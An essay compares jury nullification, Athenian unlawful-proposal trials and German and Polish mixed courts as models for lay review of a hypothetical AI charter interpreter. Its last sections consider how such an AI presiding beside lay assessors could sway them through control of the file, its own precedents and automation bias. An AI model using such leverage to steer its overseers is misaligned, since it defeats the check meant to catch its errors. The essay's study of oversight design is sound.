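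Judge Bazelon, dissenting, thought jurors would behave in the opposite way to what the court predicted. He expected prejudiced jurors to ignore the law without being told they could, and conscientious ones to obey the judge and convict against their own sense of justice. He also asked why jurors should have to learn of their power to nullify by chance if it was good for them to know about it.

Both judges were guessing, as Bazelon admitted, because nobody had tested the matter. Later evidence counts against Leventhal's belief that jurors already know of the power. Horowitz and colleagues cite a survey of New York City adults eligible for jury service in which no more than 5% knew of it. Many judges also tell jurors that they "must" convict if the prosecution proves its case. Diamond calls this a lie. She proposes that judges say only that jurors need proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict,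 which is true and does not mention the power.

### Mercy and its abuses

Northern juries convicted few people under the Fugitive Slave Act, and juries during Prohibition were reluctant to convict liquor sellers. In the South, all-white juries refused to convict white defendants of lynching and other crimes against black victims despite very strong evidence. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Conrad, who defends nullification, puts more of the blame on the prosecutors, judges and governors who built that system. He may be right, but the same legal protections for jurors shielded Northerners who hated slavery and Southerners who thought a black victim's death did not matter.

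Bazelon made the best case for jury nullification. Lawmakers cannot foresee every situation in which someone breaks the law without deserving blame, and a jury can deal with the exceptions. A run of acquittals can also show lawmakers that the public rejects a law. He thought even the acquittals in lynching cases had done some good, because revulsion at them helped the civil rights movement, though they were a terrible way to get that information. The law professor Paul Butler has urged juries to use the power against racism in the justice system by acquitting minority defendants, even some whose guilt the prosecution appears to have proved. Such an acquittal may be a judgment on the police and the courts and have little to do with the statute.

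Leventhal objected that in a democracy people should change bad laws through majority votes, whereas a single jury answers to nobody. Diamond worries about how some jurors would act if a judge invited them to follow their consciences. She imagines a juror who believes that abortion is murder and who is trying someone for killing a doctor at an abortion clinic. The juror might convict under ordinary instructions, but an appeal to conscience could persuade her to acquit. Telling her to consider the community's feelings might not help, since people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions.

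### How often juries and judges disagree

The best-known evidence comes from the 1950s, when Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials that juries had heard. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2004) repeated the exercise with 318 trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. *What Difference Does a Jury Make?* (Hans, 2012) reports comparable figures for South Korea's advisory juries.

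| Trials | Judge and jury agreed | Only the jury favoured acquittal | Only the jury favoured conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1954–58 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Four US courts, 2000–01 | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| South Korea, first four years from 2008 | 91% | about 8% | under 1% |

The Korean judges gave their verdicts after hearing the jury's advice, so they may have moved towards it. In both American studies the judges' verdicts were hypothetical, and agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix.

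Juries were more lenient than judges overall, but the last column overstates their leniency. In Kalven and Zeisel's study, judges would have acquitted in only 17% of trials, and juries convicted in about one in six of those. In the later American study, juries convicted in nearly one in three of the trials where the judge would have acquitted.

Most of the 19% was probably not nullification. Eisenberg and colleagues found that juries differed from judges mainly because they required stronger evidence to convict, and that the legal complexity of a case explained little. Judges and jurors also rated the evidence. Juries acquitted in 15 of the 113 trials in which the judge thought the case against the defendant was strong, but in only two of the 97 in which the jurors themselves thought so. This suggests that nullification was rare in these ordinary felony trials. But jurors filled in their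 questionnaires after the verdict, and some may have come to see the evidence as weak because they wanted to acquit.

Horowitz and colleagues describe an experiment suggesting that juries nullify the law in civil cases. In the case the mock juries heard, a man sued a car maker over his wife's death in an explosion caused by a faulty part, although the company had recalled the car and repeatedly tried to get the part replaced. Some juries could reduce his damages in proportion to his share of the blame, and none of them found him blameless. Others had to award him nothing if he was at all to blame, and 45% of them found him blameless. Both groups heard the same evidence, so the juries that found him blameless under the harsher rule apparently did so to avoid a result they thought unfair.

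### Telling jurors about the power

In 1985, the psychologist Irwin Horowitz tested the dispute between Leventhal and Bazelon. He played 45 six-person mock juries recordings of three trials, which concerned a murder during a robbery, a death caused by a drunk driver, and a nurse's mercy killing of a cancer patient. Some juries heard standard instructions, some a mild statement of their power to nullify, and some an explicit one.

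Diamond reports that the mild version of the instruction had no effect. The explicit version made juries less likely to convict the nurse and made no difference in the robbery case, which suggests that Leventhal's fear of chaos was exaggerated. But it also made juries more likely to convict the drunk driver, although it mentioned only acquittal. Diamond suggests that the explicit instruction weakened jurors' sense of obligation to the law in general. There were about five juries for each combination of trial and instruction, so the results needed to be replicated.

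Horowitz (1988), in another article called *Jury Nullification*, found the same pattern in 144 juries. Telling jurors about their power to nullify helped sympathetic defendants and hurt dangerous ones, whether the judge or the defence lawyer told them. It also changed how jurors used the evidence. Diamond would therefore leave the argument to defence lawyers, who can keep quiet when it would harm their client.

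Four experiments by Niedermeier, Horowitz and Kerr (1999) were more reassuring. Three of them concerned a doctor who had given a patient blood that nobody had screened for HIV. Diamond reports that explicit instructions reduced convictions but, with one exception, did not strengthen the influence of the doctor's ethnicity, sex or professional status. None of the four tested race. *Jury Nullification Instructions as Amplifiers of Bias*, however, found that mock jurors who heard about their power to nullify were more likely to convict a killer if the victim was unsympathetic, while jurors with standard instructions were unaffected by what the victim was like. In an earlier experiment, the instructions also increased the victim's influence, but in the opposite direction. It seems fairly likely that such instructions make verdicts depend more on feelings, but it is hard to predict in which direction.

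### A veto in one direction

A panel with a veto modelled on nullification could stop the state from enforcing a ruling against someone, but it could not change the interpreter's reading of the clause or order the state to do something the interpreter had forbidden.

This would protect the kidnapping ruling. The interpreter refused that search, so a furious panel would have nothing to block. A panel would probably block the tax office's search, the right result even if its members acted only out of dislike for the office. The fraud ruling would survive, because most people want the scan. It might reach a jury only when prosecutors used the scan's results against someone who had robbed pensioners, and few jurors would free him to defend the surveillance clause. The engineer would be a more sympathetic defendant, but her acquittal would not stop the scan or protect the next engineer who refused.

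The veto also fails when a misreading denies people something. If the interpreter wrongly held that the charter gives children no right to schooling, the state would close schools, and juries would have no enforcement to block. Blocking enforcement is not always safe either. The Southern juries never imposed a reading of the law on anyone, yet their acquittals left black citizens without its protection.

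If a charter includes such a veto, it should say so openly, and someone other than the interpreter should write the panel's instructions. Otherwise, an instruction that members "must" enforce the ruling could effectively remove the veto, since few members would know they had it.

### What an auditor could learn from "not guilty"

An auditor would learn almost nothing from the engineer's acquittal about whether the interpreter had misread the surveillance clause, because the four juries reached the same verdict for different reasons. A single jury could also include jurors with each of the four reasons.

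Looking at many verdicts would help only a little. If juries acquitted most engineers who refused to run the scan but convicted most other defendants, the auditor could conclude that something about these cases troubled jurors. The auditor still couldn't tell whether it was the interpreter's reading, the penalty or the likeable defendants. American researchers have faced this problem in the Bronx, where juries acquitted about 40% of black defendants charged with felonies in the mid-1990s. Some commentators called this nullification on grounds of race. Horowitz and colleagues think that conclusion is premature, because distrust of the police or the mix of crimes could also explain the figure. Plea bargaining further complicates comparisons between places, because it affects which cases reach a jury.

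Hans retells a joke about a Tennessee jury trying a poor farmer who had plainly stolen a mule. The jury's first verdict is "Not guilty, but he has to give back the mule." The judge rejects it as inconsistent and sends the jurors back to try again. They return and say he is not guilty and can keep the mule. From the first verdict, though it was improper, the judge could at least tell that the jurors believed the farmer took the mule.

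Asking for written findings would recover some of that information. But the mock juries in the car maker's case also had to state their findings, and nearly half of those under the harsher rule called the husband blameless, apparently so that he could be paid. The engineer's jurors would face the same temptation if her freedom depended on how they read the clause. It would be better to let their acquittal stand and treat it as a reason to reexamine the fraud ruling. A different group, with no power over the engineer, could then answer the question about the clause.

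## Athenian courts and the charge of making an unlawful proposal

In the fourth century BC, Athenian courts of ordinary citizens ruled on whether something the state had just decided broke existing law. That question is much closer to the one a charter panel would face than a jury's decision to acquit the phone company's engineer, which determines only what happens to her. Athenians called the charge *graphe paranomon*, roughly an indictment for an unlawful proposal. One citizen brought it against another who had proposed a decree in the Assembly, the open meeting where adult male citizens voted on public business. If the court convicted, it cancelled the decree and punished the man who had proposed it.

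### Laws above decrees

After a short-lived oligarchy fell in 403 BC, the Athenians began to distinguish laws, which were general and permanent, from decrees, which dealt with a particular person or occasion. A new law provided that no decree could have more authority than a law. Canevaro, in *Athenian Constitutionalism*, points out that Athens had no separate constitution. Every law outranked every decree, whether the law defined the rights of citizens or regulated a single sanctuary, so a decree could conflict with a law in many small and specific ways.

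The charge was older than this distinction. In *Law, Politics, and the Graphe Paranomon in Fourth-Century Athens*, Yunis (1988) dates the first certain case to 415 BC. In 406, Callixenus proposed that the Assembly judge a group of victorious generals together for failing to pick up survivors after a sea battle. A citizen named Euryptolemus tried to indict the proposal but withdrew under threat, and the Assembly condemned eight generals to death. Someone who challenged the fraud ruling while the public was celebrating it might need similar courage.

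The Athenians came to see the charge as a protection for democracy. According to *Isonomia*, the oligarchs who twice overthrew the democracy in the late fifth century promptly abolished the charge both times.

### From challenge to verdict

A challenger could object to a proposal during the Assembly meeting. *The Arginousai Trial and «Judicial Review»* describes a case in which the politician Androtion attacked a proposal at a preliminary vote, before the Assembly had debated it. A challenger swore to prosecute, which suspended the decree until the trial. He also had to submit a written indictment naming the laws the decree contradicted, with their texts attached. The proposer was at personal risk for only a year, a limit that *The Time Limit (Prothesmia) in the Graphe Paranomon* (Giannadaki 2014) establishes from the ancient sources.

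Most of what follows about the courts comes from *Making Direct Democracy Work* (Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren, 2017). Each year the city drew 6,000 jurors by lot from volunteers aged thirty or over. On the morning of a trial, officials drew lots again among those who turned up, and then once more to assign them to courts, largely to prevent bribery. A charge of making an unlawful proposal needed at least 501 jurors. They had sworn to vote according to the laws and the decrees, in an oath whose opening is quoted in *Nomos and Psephisma in Fourth-Century Athens* (Hansen, 1978).

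A court usually spent a whole day on a case of this kind, whereas the Assembly dealt with several matters in half a day. No judge presided in the modern sense, and there were no lawyers, although litigants could pay somebody to write their speeches. The accuser spoke and the defendant replied. The accuser often displayed a copy of the law beside a copy of the decree so that the jurors could see the conflict. The jurors then voted by secret ballot, without discussing the case or giving reasons.

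The penalties could be ruinous. One defendant had to pay ten talents, or 60,000 drachmas, more than sixty years' pay for a labourer even at the higher wages of the late fourth century. A man convicted three times lost his political rights. To avoid the risk, politicians sometimes paid somebody else to propose their decrees.

Accusers also took a risk. Anyone who won less than a fifth of the votes had to pay 1,000 drachmas, more than a year's wages, and could never bring such a charge again. In a court of 501, an accuser needed 101 votes to avoid this penalty and a majority to win. An accuser who dropped the case paid the same fine.

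### Against the law, and bad for the city

Prosecutors usually made two kinds of argument. One was that the decree contradicted a law. The other was that it would harm Athens or, if it honoured somebody, that he did not deserve the honour. Yunis calls these the legal and political pleas, and they correspond fairly closely to fidelity and acceptability.

The clearest example is *Against Aristocrates*, which the orator Demosthenes wrote for Euthycles to deliver in 352/1 BC. Aristocrates had proposed a decree in honour of Charidemus, a mercenary commander. Near the start, Demosthenes promises to show that the decree is against the laws, that it is bad for the city, and that Charidemus is unworthy of it. The speech takes these points in order, first going through a series of statutes that the decree supposedly breaks, then turning to past events and Charidemus's career. At the end of the legal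 part, Demosthenes warns the jurors that defendants with no answer on the law will talk only about politics.

About twenty years later, he did much the same himself. In 336 BC Ctesiphon had proposed that Athens give Demosthenes a gold crown for his public services. Demosthenes' rival Aeschines indicted Ctesiphon, but the case did not come to trial until 330.

Aeschines began with the law, citing a statute against crowning officials who had not yet submitted their final accounts (in the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts). Demosthenes was in charge of building the city's walls at the time. Aeschines expected the defence to say that this was only a "commission", not an "office", so he quoted the law's definition of an office, which covered superintendents of public works and anyone who handled state business for more than thirty days. He then had the laws read out.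 He also argued that other statutes forbade proclaiming the crown in the theatre.

Lay jurors could follow this argument because the text defined the disputed word, "office", and they could compare that definition with the job Demosthenes had held.

Most of Aeschines' speech has no bearing on when a city may crown an official. In *The Speeches of Aeschines*, he tells the jurors that Demosthenes flattered ambassadors from Macedon, Athens' great enemy, by laying out cushions and rugs for them in the theatre and hiring mules for their journey home. He adds that when King Philip of Macedon died, Demosthenes dressed in white and gave thanks, only a week after losing his own daughter. Aeschines argues that a bad father could never be a safe guide to the people.

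Aeschines tried to link the two halves by claiming that all the laws forbade false statements in decrees, and that Ctesiphon's praise of Demosthenes was false. This turned dislike of Demosthenes into a legal argument, but Yunis notes that Aeschines quoted no such law and presumably could not find one.

Demosthenes answered the legal argument briefly. In Perseids' *On the Crown*, he says that the thanks were for money he had given the city, that no law made such gifts subject to audit, and that Aeschines should produce one if it exists. Yunis finds "more bluster than argument" in this reply. Demosthenes spent nearly all his time defending his record, and told the jurors that their task was to examine his policies and decide what was good for the city. They gave Aeschines less than a fifth of their votes. Aeschines could not or would not pay the fine and went into exile.

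### When the two arguments pointed in opposite directions

The German legal historian Hans Julius Wolff thought this was the only well-documented case in which jurors acquitted although the accuser's legal argument was beyond dispute. Another acquittal looks similar. After Macedon defeated Athens at Chaeronea in 338 BC, the orator Hyperides won approval for emergency measures that included freeing slaves, recalling exiles and restoring rights to men who had lost them. When his accuser asked whether he had not read the laws that forbade this, Hyperides replied that Macedonian weapons had blocked his view.

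He had nearly admitted that the decree was unlawful, and the jurors acquitted him because the need was grave. The interpreter in the fraud ruling reads the same exception into the surveillance clause. The danger to Athens was far greater than the danger to the pensioners' savings, and a court may be right to excuse an emergency measure. But the verdict, like the engineer's acquittal, does not show whether the jurors thought the measure was lawful.

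At least one court seems to have gone against a popular decision. In 349/8 the Assembly voted, apparently unanimously, for Apollodorus's proposal to allow surplus revenue to go into the military fund. His enemy Stephanus indicted him and won. A reviewer of the fraud ruling would hope for this kind of result. However, the only account comes from Apollodorus's side, and Yunis thinks Stephanus must also have argued against the war policy that the money was meant to support. The jurors may have changed their minds about the war.

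### Legal review, second vote or political weapon

Historians disagree about what Athenian jurors were supposed to do. Wolff saw the trials as legal review, which politicians abused when they brought in other matters. Mogens Herman Hansen, who compiled the standard list of cases, saw them mainly as political trials in which speakers could sometimes leave out the legal argument. Yunis argues that an accuser needed both legal and political arguments to win.

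Hansen's main evidence for a conviction without a legal argument is a speech by Apollodorus, which describes courts cancelling grants of citizenship because the new citizen was unworthy. Yunis replies that Apollodorus paraphrased the citizenship law when he could have quoted it, and that this blurred the difference between being unworthy and being unlawfully chosen. In the surviving prosecutions of citizenship grants, the accuser always compares the decree with a law and argues unworthiness separately. Yunis's reply seems convincing, although only a few of the speeches survive.

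Other scholars ask which rules the courts protected. *Lanni on Judicial Review and the Athenian 'Constitution'* (2010) summarises Adriaan Lanni's argument that accusers consistently presented the measures they attacked as threats to democratic procedure, so review preserved the people's way of making decisions more than any particular values. Mark Sundahl, whose work Canevaro discusses, collected the arguments based on laws that the clerk read out. The most common concerned breaches of procedure and minute contradictions with particular statutes, and arguments from broad principle were rarer than Wolff had supposed. Lyttkens and colleagues report Melissa Schwartzberg's view that the penalties made existing laws more credible, because an Assembly whose membership changed between meetings could otherwise reverse itself at any time. *Judicial Review by the People Themselves* (Carugati, Calvert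 and Weingast, 2023) treats Athens as a case of popular constitutionalism in practice.

Lyttkens and colleagues suspect that politicians also used the charge to learn how much support they and their rivals had, since a vote by several hundred randomly chosen citizens worked rather like an opinion poll. Attacking a rival's honours was a fairly easy way to find out. Hansen counted 35 known cases between 403 and 322 BC, of which 18 concerned honours or grants of citizenship.

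That figure is weaker evidence of political rivalry than it looks. Honours and citizenship also made up 54% of the Assembly decrees whose content historians know, so accusers picking decrees at random would have produced a share close to the 51% found among prosecutions. Lyttkens and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures closely, because most of the decrees survive as inscriptions, while nearly all the prosecutions are known from literary texts. Those texts also over-represent quarrels between famous men. Hansen guesses that courts heard about one case a month, or some 800 in all, and most defendants in the cases with no surviving record may have been much less prominent.

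Yunis's account fits the surviving speeches best. Accusers would hardly have put a careful legal argument first every time if jurors did not care about it, but defendants could win without a good answer to it. If that is right, an Athenian court needed a legal reason to strike down a decree, and could keep one that was unlawful but popular. On the surveillance rulings, a similar panel would probably reach the same results as a jury with a veto, cancelling the tax search and letting the fraud scan stand.

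### The charge against an unsuitable law

A separate version of the charge applied to anyone who had introduced a law that was not *epitedeios*. Translators often write "inexpedient", which makes the question sound purely political. Canevaro argues that *epitedeios* meant "fit for a particular purpose", as when the historian Herodotus calls Marathon the best ground in Attica for cavalry. A new law had to fit the existing laws as a whole. Demosthenes compared a bad law to a counterfeit coin, and Canevaro takes the point to be that one false coin makes people doubt all the others. Only six cases on this charge are known from the speeches.

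The Athenian procedure for changing the law may be more useful to the drafters of a charter than the charge itself. In Canevaro's reconstruction, parts of which Hansen disputes, the Assembly first voted on whether to consider new laws. Anyone could then propose one, but had to publicise it for a month. If the proposal contradicted an existing law, the proposer had to get that law repealed in court, where advocates elected by the Assembly defended it. A separate body of lawmakers then voted on the new law. Any citizen could prosecute a proposer who had skipped a step or left a contradictory law in place.

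The interpreter in the fraud ruling changes the surveillance clause without any of this. A charter could require it to declare when a ruling departs from an earlier reading, and appoint somebody to defend the earlier one. That would not catch a departure the interpreter failed to notice or report, so outsiders would still need the right to challenge rulings.

### What a charter panel could borrow

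Putting the two texts side by side is the easiest Athenian practice to copy. Jurors who read "without a warrant that names that person" next to a ruling that allows searches without a warrant can see the conflict without legal training. The method helps less when a law's wording is vague. Athenian laws often left key terms undefined, so jurors had to rely on a shared understanding of what words such as "theft" meant.

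Athenian jurors also took no instructions from an expert. Nobody could tell them that a question was too technical for them or slowly narrow their powers, as American judges did to juries. Without an expert, they depended on the litigants to tell them what the law said, and Apollodorus's paraphrase shows how a speaker could exploit this. The opposing litigant's equal chance to speak was their protection. A panel that reviewed an interpreter would need someone who could argue against the ruling as ably as the interpreter defends it, and who could find the relevant texts without the interpreter's help.

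The lack of written reasons caused the same trouble in Athens as in modern jury trials. The son of the man who had to pay ten talents later claimed that the jurors had actually thought his father's decree lawful. Yunis calls this close to preposterous, since jurors did nothing but vote, but there were no written reasons to contradict him. The lack of reasons also had one advantage, since a verdict might persuade later courts but did not bind them, so a mistaken one did not change the law.

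The penalty for failed accusers is harder to copy safely. It was meant to discourage frivolous cases, and a permanent interpreter that issued millions of rulings would certainly attract some. But the Athenian rule punished any accuser who won less than a fifth of the votes, whether his case was weak or just unpopular. If Wolff was right about the crown case, Aeschines had the law on his side and still lost badly enough to be ruined. The rule also didn't stop people who prosecuted for money, such as Aristogeiton, whose many cases earned him the nickname "watchdog of the people". It favored politicians with loyal supporters, who could be fairly sure of a fifth of the votes, over unknown citizens with good legal points.

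Anyone who challenged the fraud ruling would be in the unknown citizen's position, and a fine of a year's wages would probably deter most people. A charter could have the panel answer the question about the text separately from whether its members want the scan, and apply the threshold only to the answer about the text. It could also penalize only challengers who cannot point to any words that the ruling contradicts. Aeschines would have passed that test easily, because he had the clerk read the words aloud.

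## Lay assessors beside professional judges, and beside a machine

Athenian jurors voted without an expert in the room. In Germany, lay assessors discuss the case with a professional judge, and their votes count as much as the judge's. Machura (2016), in *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal*, reports that well over 100,000 Germans serve as lay judges, about 60,000 of them in criminal courts. A mixed court looks like a good model for charter review because the professional can explain technical terms that lay readers would miss, but the lay members may then adopt the professional's reading, and a review needs them to notice when that reading is wrong.

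### From the file to the vote

The typical German mixed court, the *Schöffengericht*, tries crimes for which the prosecution expects a prison sentence of two to four years. One professional judge presides over two lay assessors. The procedure, as Machura and Rönnau, in *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Justice System*, describe it, runs roughly like this:

1. The presiding judge reads the file, which mainly reflects the police investigation, and sends the case to trial only if a conviction seems likely.
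2. On the day of the trial, the judge introduces the case to the assessors, who normally haven't seen the file. Some judges give a neutral outline, some explain nothing, and some try to influence the assessors.
3. In court, the judge questions witnesses first and introduces most of the evidence. The assessors may ask questions but seldom do, partly because they don't know what is in the file.
4. The three deliberate in private on law, facts and punishment. The judge leads the discussion and makes a proposal. If they vote, the assessors vote before the judge.
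5. A conviction or a sentence needs a two-thirds majority. Two votes out of three are enough, so the assessors can overrule the judge if they agree with each other, and the judge can overrule one assessor with the other's help.
6. The judge writes the judgment. The assessors neither draft it nor sign it.

Lay members have less power on larger panels. In the most serious criminal cases, three professionals usually sit with two assessors. A conviction then takes four votes, so the two assessors can block a conviction but cannot secure one on their own. Administrative courts, where citizens challenge decisions by the authorities, sometimes use the same numbers but need only a simple majority, so the three professionals can outvote both lay members. Lay members of these courts do have the right to read the files, though.

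### How often lay members change the result

Asking presiding judges is the easiest way to find out whether lay members matter, and Casper and Zeisel (1972) did this in West Germany for *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts*. Machura quotes Casper's summary that the lay judges exercised independent judgment and brought the community's values into the courts. This evidence is second-hand, since a judge who persuaded two lay members may sincerely remember that everyone agreed.

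Panels in Poland's ordinary criminal courts also had one professional and two lay judges. From 1964 to 1967, the Polish Academy of Sciences ran a study in which trainee judges working as court clerks observed 257 deliberations and reported on them without identifying the cases. The panels did not know about the study. *Lay Judges in the Polish Criminal Courts* (Pomorski, 1975) gives the results.

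| What happened in the deliberation | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The professional judge took no account of the lay judges | 20.6% |
| The professional kept up some formalities but visibly imposed an opinion | 31.1% |
| The professional invited the lay judges to propose a result, and they did not | 8.0% |
| Everyone discussed the case, and the lay judges spoke before they knew the professional's opinion | 40.3% |

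Pomorski says that the professional judge clearly dominated about 60% of the deliberations, a figure that combines the first three rows. In the third row, however, the judge offered the lay members an opening and they didn't take it. The judge therefore dominated about 52% of the deliberations, and the other 8% look more like passivity by the lay members.

The lay judges formally outvoted the professional in only 16 cases, or 6.3%, but the observers recorded a clear lay influence in almost 40%. In one case, the lay judges wanted to suspend a sentence. The professional objected that she had suspended many sentences recently and that her superiors would criticise her for it. She eventually gave in and the decision was unanimous, so a count of the votes would not show the lay judges' influence.

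Most of this influence was on sentences, usually in the defendant's favour, and the lay judges rarely changed a decision on guilt. A sentence depends largely on what seems fair within wide limits, whereas guilt depends on whether the facts match the words of a statute. The lay judges therefore had the most influence where the statute left the most room for judgment. This is evidence that they can bring popular ideas of justice into court, but weaker evidence that they can correct a professional's reading of the law.

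The appeals are better evidence of fidelity. When an outvoted professional filed a dissent, the appeal court sided with the lay judges in 42% of cases. Polish appeal courts had no lay members, so in these cases professional judges agreed with lay judges over a fellow professional. Pomorski doesn't say how many appeals there were, and some may have concerned only the sentence. Still, this is some evidence that lay judges who outvote a professional are often right by lawyers' own standards.

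The study also suggests caution about relying on professionals' views of lay judges, since the observers found a good deal more lay influence than the professionals reported. In an accompanying survey, 46% of Polish judges thought that lay judges had no influence on verdicts, and 73% of prosecutors and 85% of defence lawyers thought they rarely had any.

In Germany, Machura surveyed 568 assessors in the lower criminal courts of Bochum and Frankfurt in the late 1990s, and 301 lay members of administrative courts in 2000. More than 70% of the first group and about half of the second said that at least some cases during their service would have ended differently without lay judges. People who give up their time to serve have a motive to believe this. Asked about their most recent day in court, members of the second group said they had seldom upheld a different opinion against a professional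 judge. Machura also cites a study by Glöckner and Landsberg, in which assessors said they would have favoured a different opinion from the professional judges' in only 4% to 5% of cases.

Under the Vichy regime during the Second World War, France replaced its all-citizen jury with a mixed court, and conviction rates rose. The professional judges may have pulled the lay members towards conviction, but these figures can't establish that. Hans warns against relying on them alone, because changes in legal doctrine or procedure could also raise convictions, and lawyers may take different cases to trial, or argue them differently, when the decision-maker changes. An authoritarian government at war probably changed several of these things at once.

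### Why lay members go along

The usual explanation for lay assessors' deference to professional judges is status characteristics theory, a sociological account of small groups working on a shared task. Members estimate how much each person can contribute, often from outward signs such as education or occupation. They give more attention to those from whom they expect more, and those people gain more influence as a result. In a courtroom, everyone expects the judge to know best because the judge has a law degree.

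*Lay Participation in Decision Making* (Ivkovic, 1997) applied the theory to mixed courts in two regions of Croatia. Lay judges there rarely asked questions, disagreed with the professional judges or outvoted them. The professionals regarded the lay judges' comments in deliberation as infrequent and unimportant. These findings fit the theory, but it also predicts that professionals would undervalue good comments from lay people, so their low opinion is poor evidence that the comments were bad.

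The theory gets some further support from Germany, where professional judges tend to have more respect for lay judges with relevant expertise than for other lay judges. The evidence on education is mixed. Better-educated lay judges had more influence in Poland, but in Machura's administrative courts, neither formal education nor years served made a significant difference to whether a lay member's dissenting opinion prevailed. Lay members were more likely to prevail if they had read the file or felt that the professionals accepted them. *In the Name of the People* (2021), a chapter on German criminal courts, likewise reports that assessors are most active in deliberations when the presiding judge treats them as partners with equal rights.

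Machura thinks that critics, especially American ones, misread the low number of disagreements. Police, prosecutors and judges filter out weak criminal cases before trial, and many of the remaining defendants plead guilty. Assessors tend to be middle-class, well educated and in their fifties or sixties, so their views often resemble the judge's. German courts also prefer consensus to formal votes. The panel talks until everyone seems to agree, and many members leave feeling that the decision is roughly what they had in mind. A lay member may therefore have changed the outcome without anyone being outvoted.

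This is a reasonable defence of the German courts, and the Polish judge who gave in over the suspended sentence shows how such influence can disappear from the record. The defence is less helpful to somebody designing a charter review, because if most cases are uncontroversial, the lay members rarely have a misreading to catch, and we can learn little from their agreement about whether they would catch one. An auditor who sees only a consensus can't tell whether the lay members were convinced, gave way, or had agreed from the start.

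### When the judge says the law is clear

Machura, citing a study by Maira Baderschneider, reports that lay members of German administrative courts do not vote against the law once the professional judges have explained that it is unequivocal. That part of her research relied on interviews with 24 professional and lay judges, as well as with lawyers, so it shows what people said about these courts, not how a large sample voted.

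If it is right, it undermines the claim that lay people asked about a text merely report what they want, since these lay members presumably disliked some of the results they voted for. In the fraud case, a presiding judge could probably persuade the lay members to vote against a measure they supported by explaining that the surveillance clause plainly forbids a scan without a warrant. An Athenian court or a jury with a veto would have been unlikely to vote against a measure it supported.

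Unfortunately, the lay members would be relying on the judge's explanation. If the judge told them that the clause clearly allows searches in cases of grave need, they would probably accept that too, and more happily. In an ordinary court this does little harm, since professional judges usually describe clear law correctly and an appeal court can step in when they don't. But the review of an interpreter is meant to check whether its account of the law is correct. Lay members who defer to that account would miss the interpreter's mistakes, even if they kept their own wishes out of their reading of the charter.

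An experienced German judge whom Machura cites thought lay assessors were as well qualified as professional judges to understand what happened in a case and decide the punishment. He thought professionals were better only at applying the letter of the law to a case, a skill that a test of fidelity also requires.

Lay people sit on at least one court that interprets a founding text, the constitutional court of Brandenburg, the German state that surrounds Berlin. This is the closest existing parallel to lay people reading a charter alongside lawyers, but the main German surveys don't cover it. Machura, whose surveys cover criminal and administrative courts, mentions it only in passing, and Rönnau leaves constitutional courts out of his overview. It would be useful to know whether the lay judges there ever dissent on the meaning of the constitution, and whether any lawyers join them.

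### Losing a vote and keeping the pen

Two assessors can outvote a German judge only if they vote together. Rennig (2001), in *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement*, concludes from anecdotal evidence that their chance of prevailing is close to zero unless they agree when deliberation starts. A judge in the minority has a good chance of winning over one assessor, which is enough for a majority. A lone assessor is more likely to give in than to persuade the other two.

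If the assessors outvote the judge, the judge still has to write the judgment. Rennig points out that the judge cannot cancel the decision but can write reasons that help an appeal against it succeed. He thinks this can undermine an acquittal or a lenient sentence as well as a conviction, though he leaves the question of how many judges do it to future research. Machura collects reports of other tactics. Some judges have put obvious mistakes into the written judgment to force a reversal, or let the losing side know that they disagreed with the decision. A judge may also announce the result with the word "nevertheless". Some have found reasons to postpone a case because they did not want to work with the assessors assigned to it.

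### An AI in the presiding seat

If a charter required the interpreter to sit with two lay assessors and gave each of the three one vote, the interpreter would have all the advantages of a German presiding judge, most of them in a stronger form. It would have read the entire file, including every submission and earlier ruling, and would write the briefing from which the assessors learned about the case. It could answer any legal question at once and would draft the reasons for the decision afterwards.

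The interpreter would also have stronger versions of two arguments that professional judges already use. The first is an appeal to the courts' usual practice. Researchers in Austria noted that judges may win over a dissenting assessor by citing this practice, which only the judge knows. A lay assessor in Machura's study wrote that colleagues often ask the judge how courts have decided similar cases, and that the answer can control the result. Under the charter, the interpreter itself would have decided the similar cases. If it had already allowed one search without a warrant, it could truthfully tell the assessors in the tax case that its practice supported another. The second argument is that a higher court will see the case differently. A permanent interpreter might have no court above it, but it could truthfully predict how it would rule the next time.

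The interpreter might also persuade assessors simply by explaining its rulings well, since satisfying explanations made an expert seem more expert to mock jurors. An assessor can at least check whether a clause contains an exception that the interpreter cites. But the kidnapping ruling depends on whether a warrant for an account "names" its owner, and a skilful advocate could probably persuade many people of either answer.

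Assessors may defer to a machine even if it does not persuade them. People tend to follow a computer's recommendations with too little scrutiny, even when other information contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias. Assessors who could not follow the legal argument would have an obvious reason to do this, and the Polish examiners who marked language models' legal answers warned that poor work could look professional to non-experts. Status theory also suggests that assessors would defer if they expect a machine to know the charter better than they do. But people in the robot-court experiments rated machine judges as somewhat less fair than human ones, so some assessors might start out suspicious. Suspicion could make them resist faithful rulings as well as unfaithful ones. Nobody seems to have tested a panel on which lay people vote beside a machine.

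Experienced German assessors learn the habits of the judges they sit with and can prepare to counterbalance them. This might be easier if a single machine interpreter presided over every panel, because assessors across the country could compare notes and learn where its explanations tend to go wrong. But an error in its explanation would also reach every panel at once, and would be harder to notice than one human court's mistake, which stands out against the others.

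Lay members could also be useful for their independence, which requires no legal skill. A quarter of the Polish professional judges surveyed thought that lay members made the court more independent. One explained that professionals answered to their superiors for carrying out official criminal policy, while a lay judge didn't care about it. A machine interpreter might similarly reflect the wishes of the organisation that trains it. Lay assessors would not depend on that organisation, though they would still need some way to notice its influence on the machine.

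### More assessors, and earlier answers

The German Lay Judge Association wants lay judges to be in the majority on every mixed court, and Machura considers it proven that they need a clear majority to have their full influence. A larger majority would help against a persuasive interpreter only up to a point. The table gives the chance that the lay view still prevails if all the lay members initially reject the interpreter's reading, the interpreter wins over each of them independently with the same probability, and the panel then decides by simple majority.

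| Chance of winning over each lay member | Two lay members and the interpreter | Six lay members and the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 90% |
| 30% | 49% | 74% |
| 50% | 25% | 34% |
| 70% | 9% | 7% |

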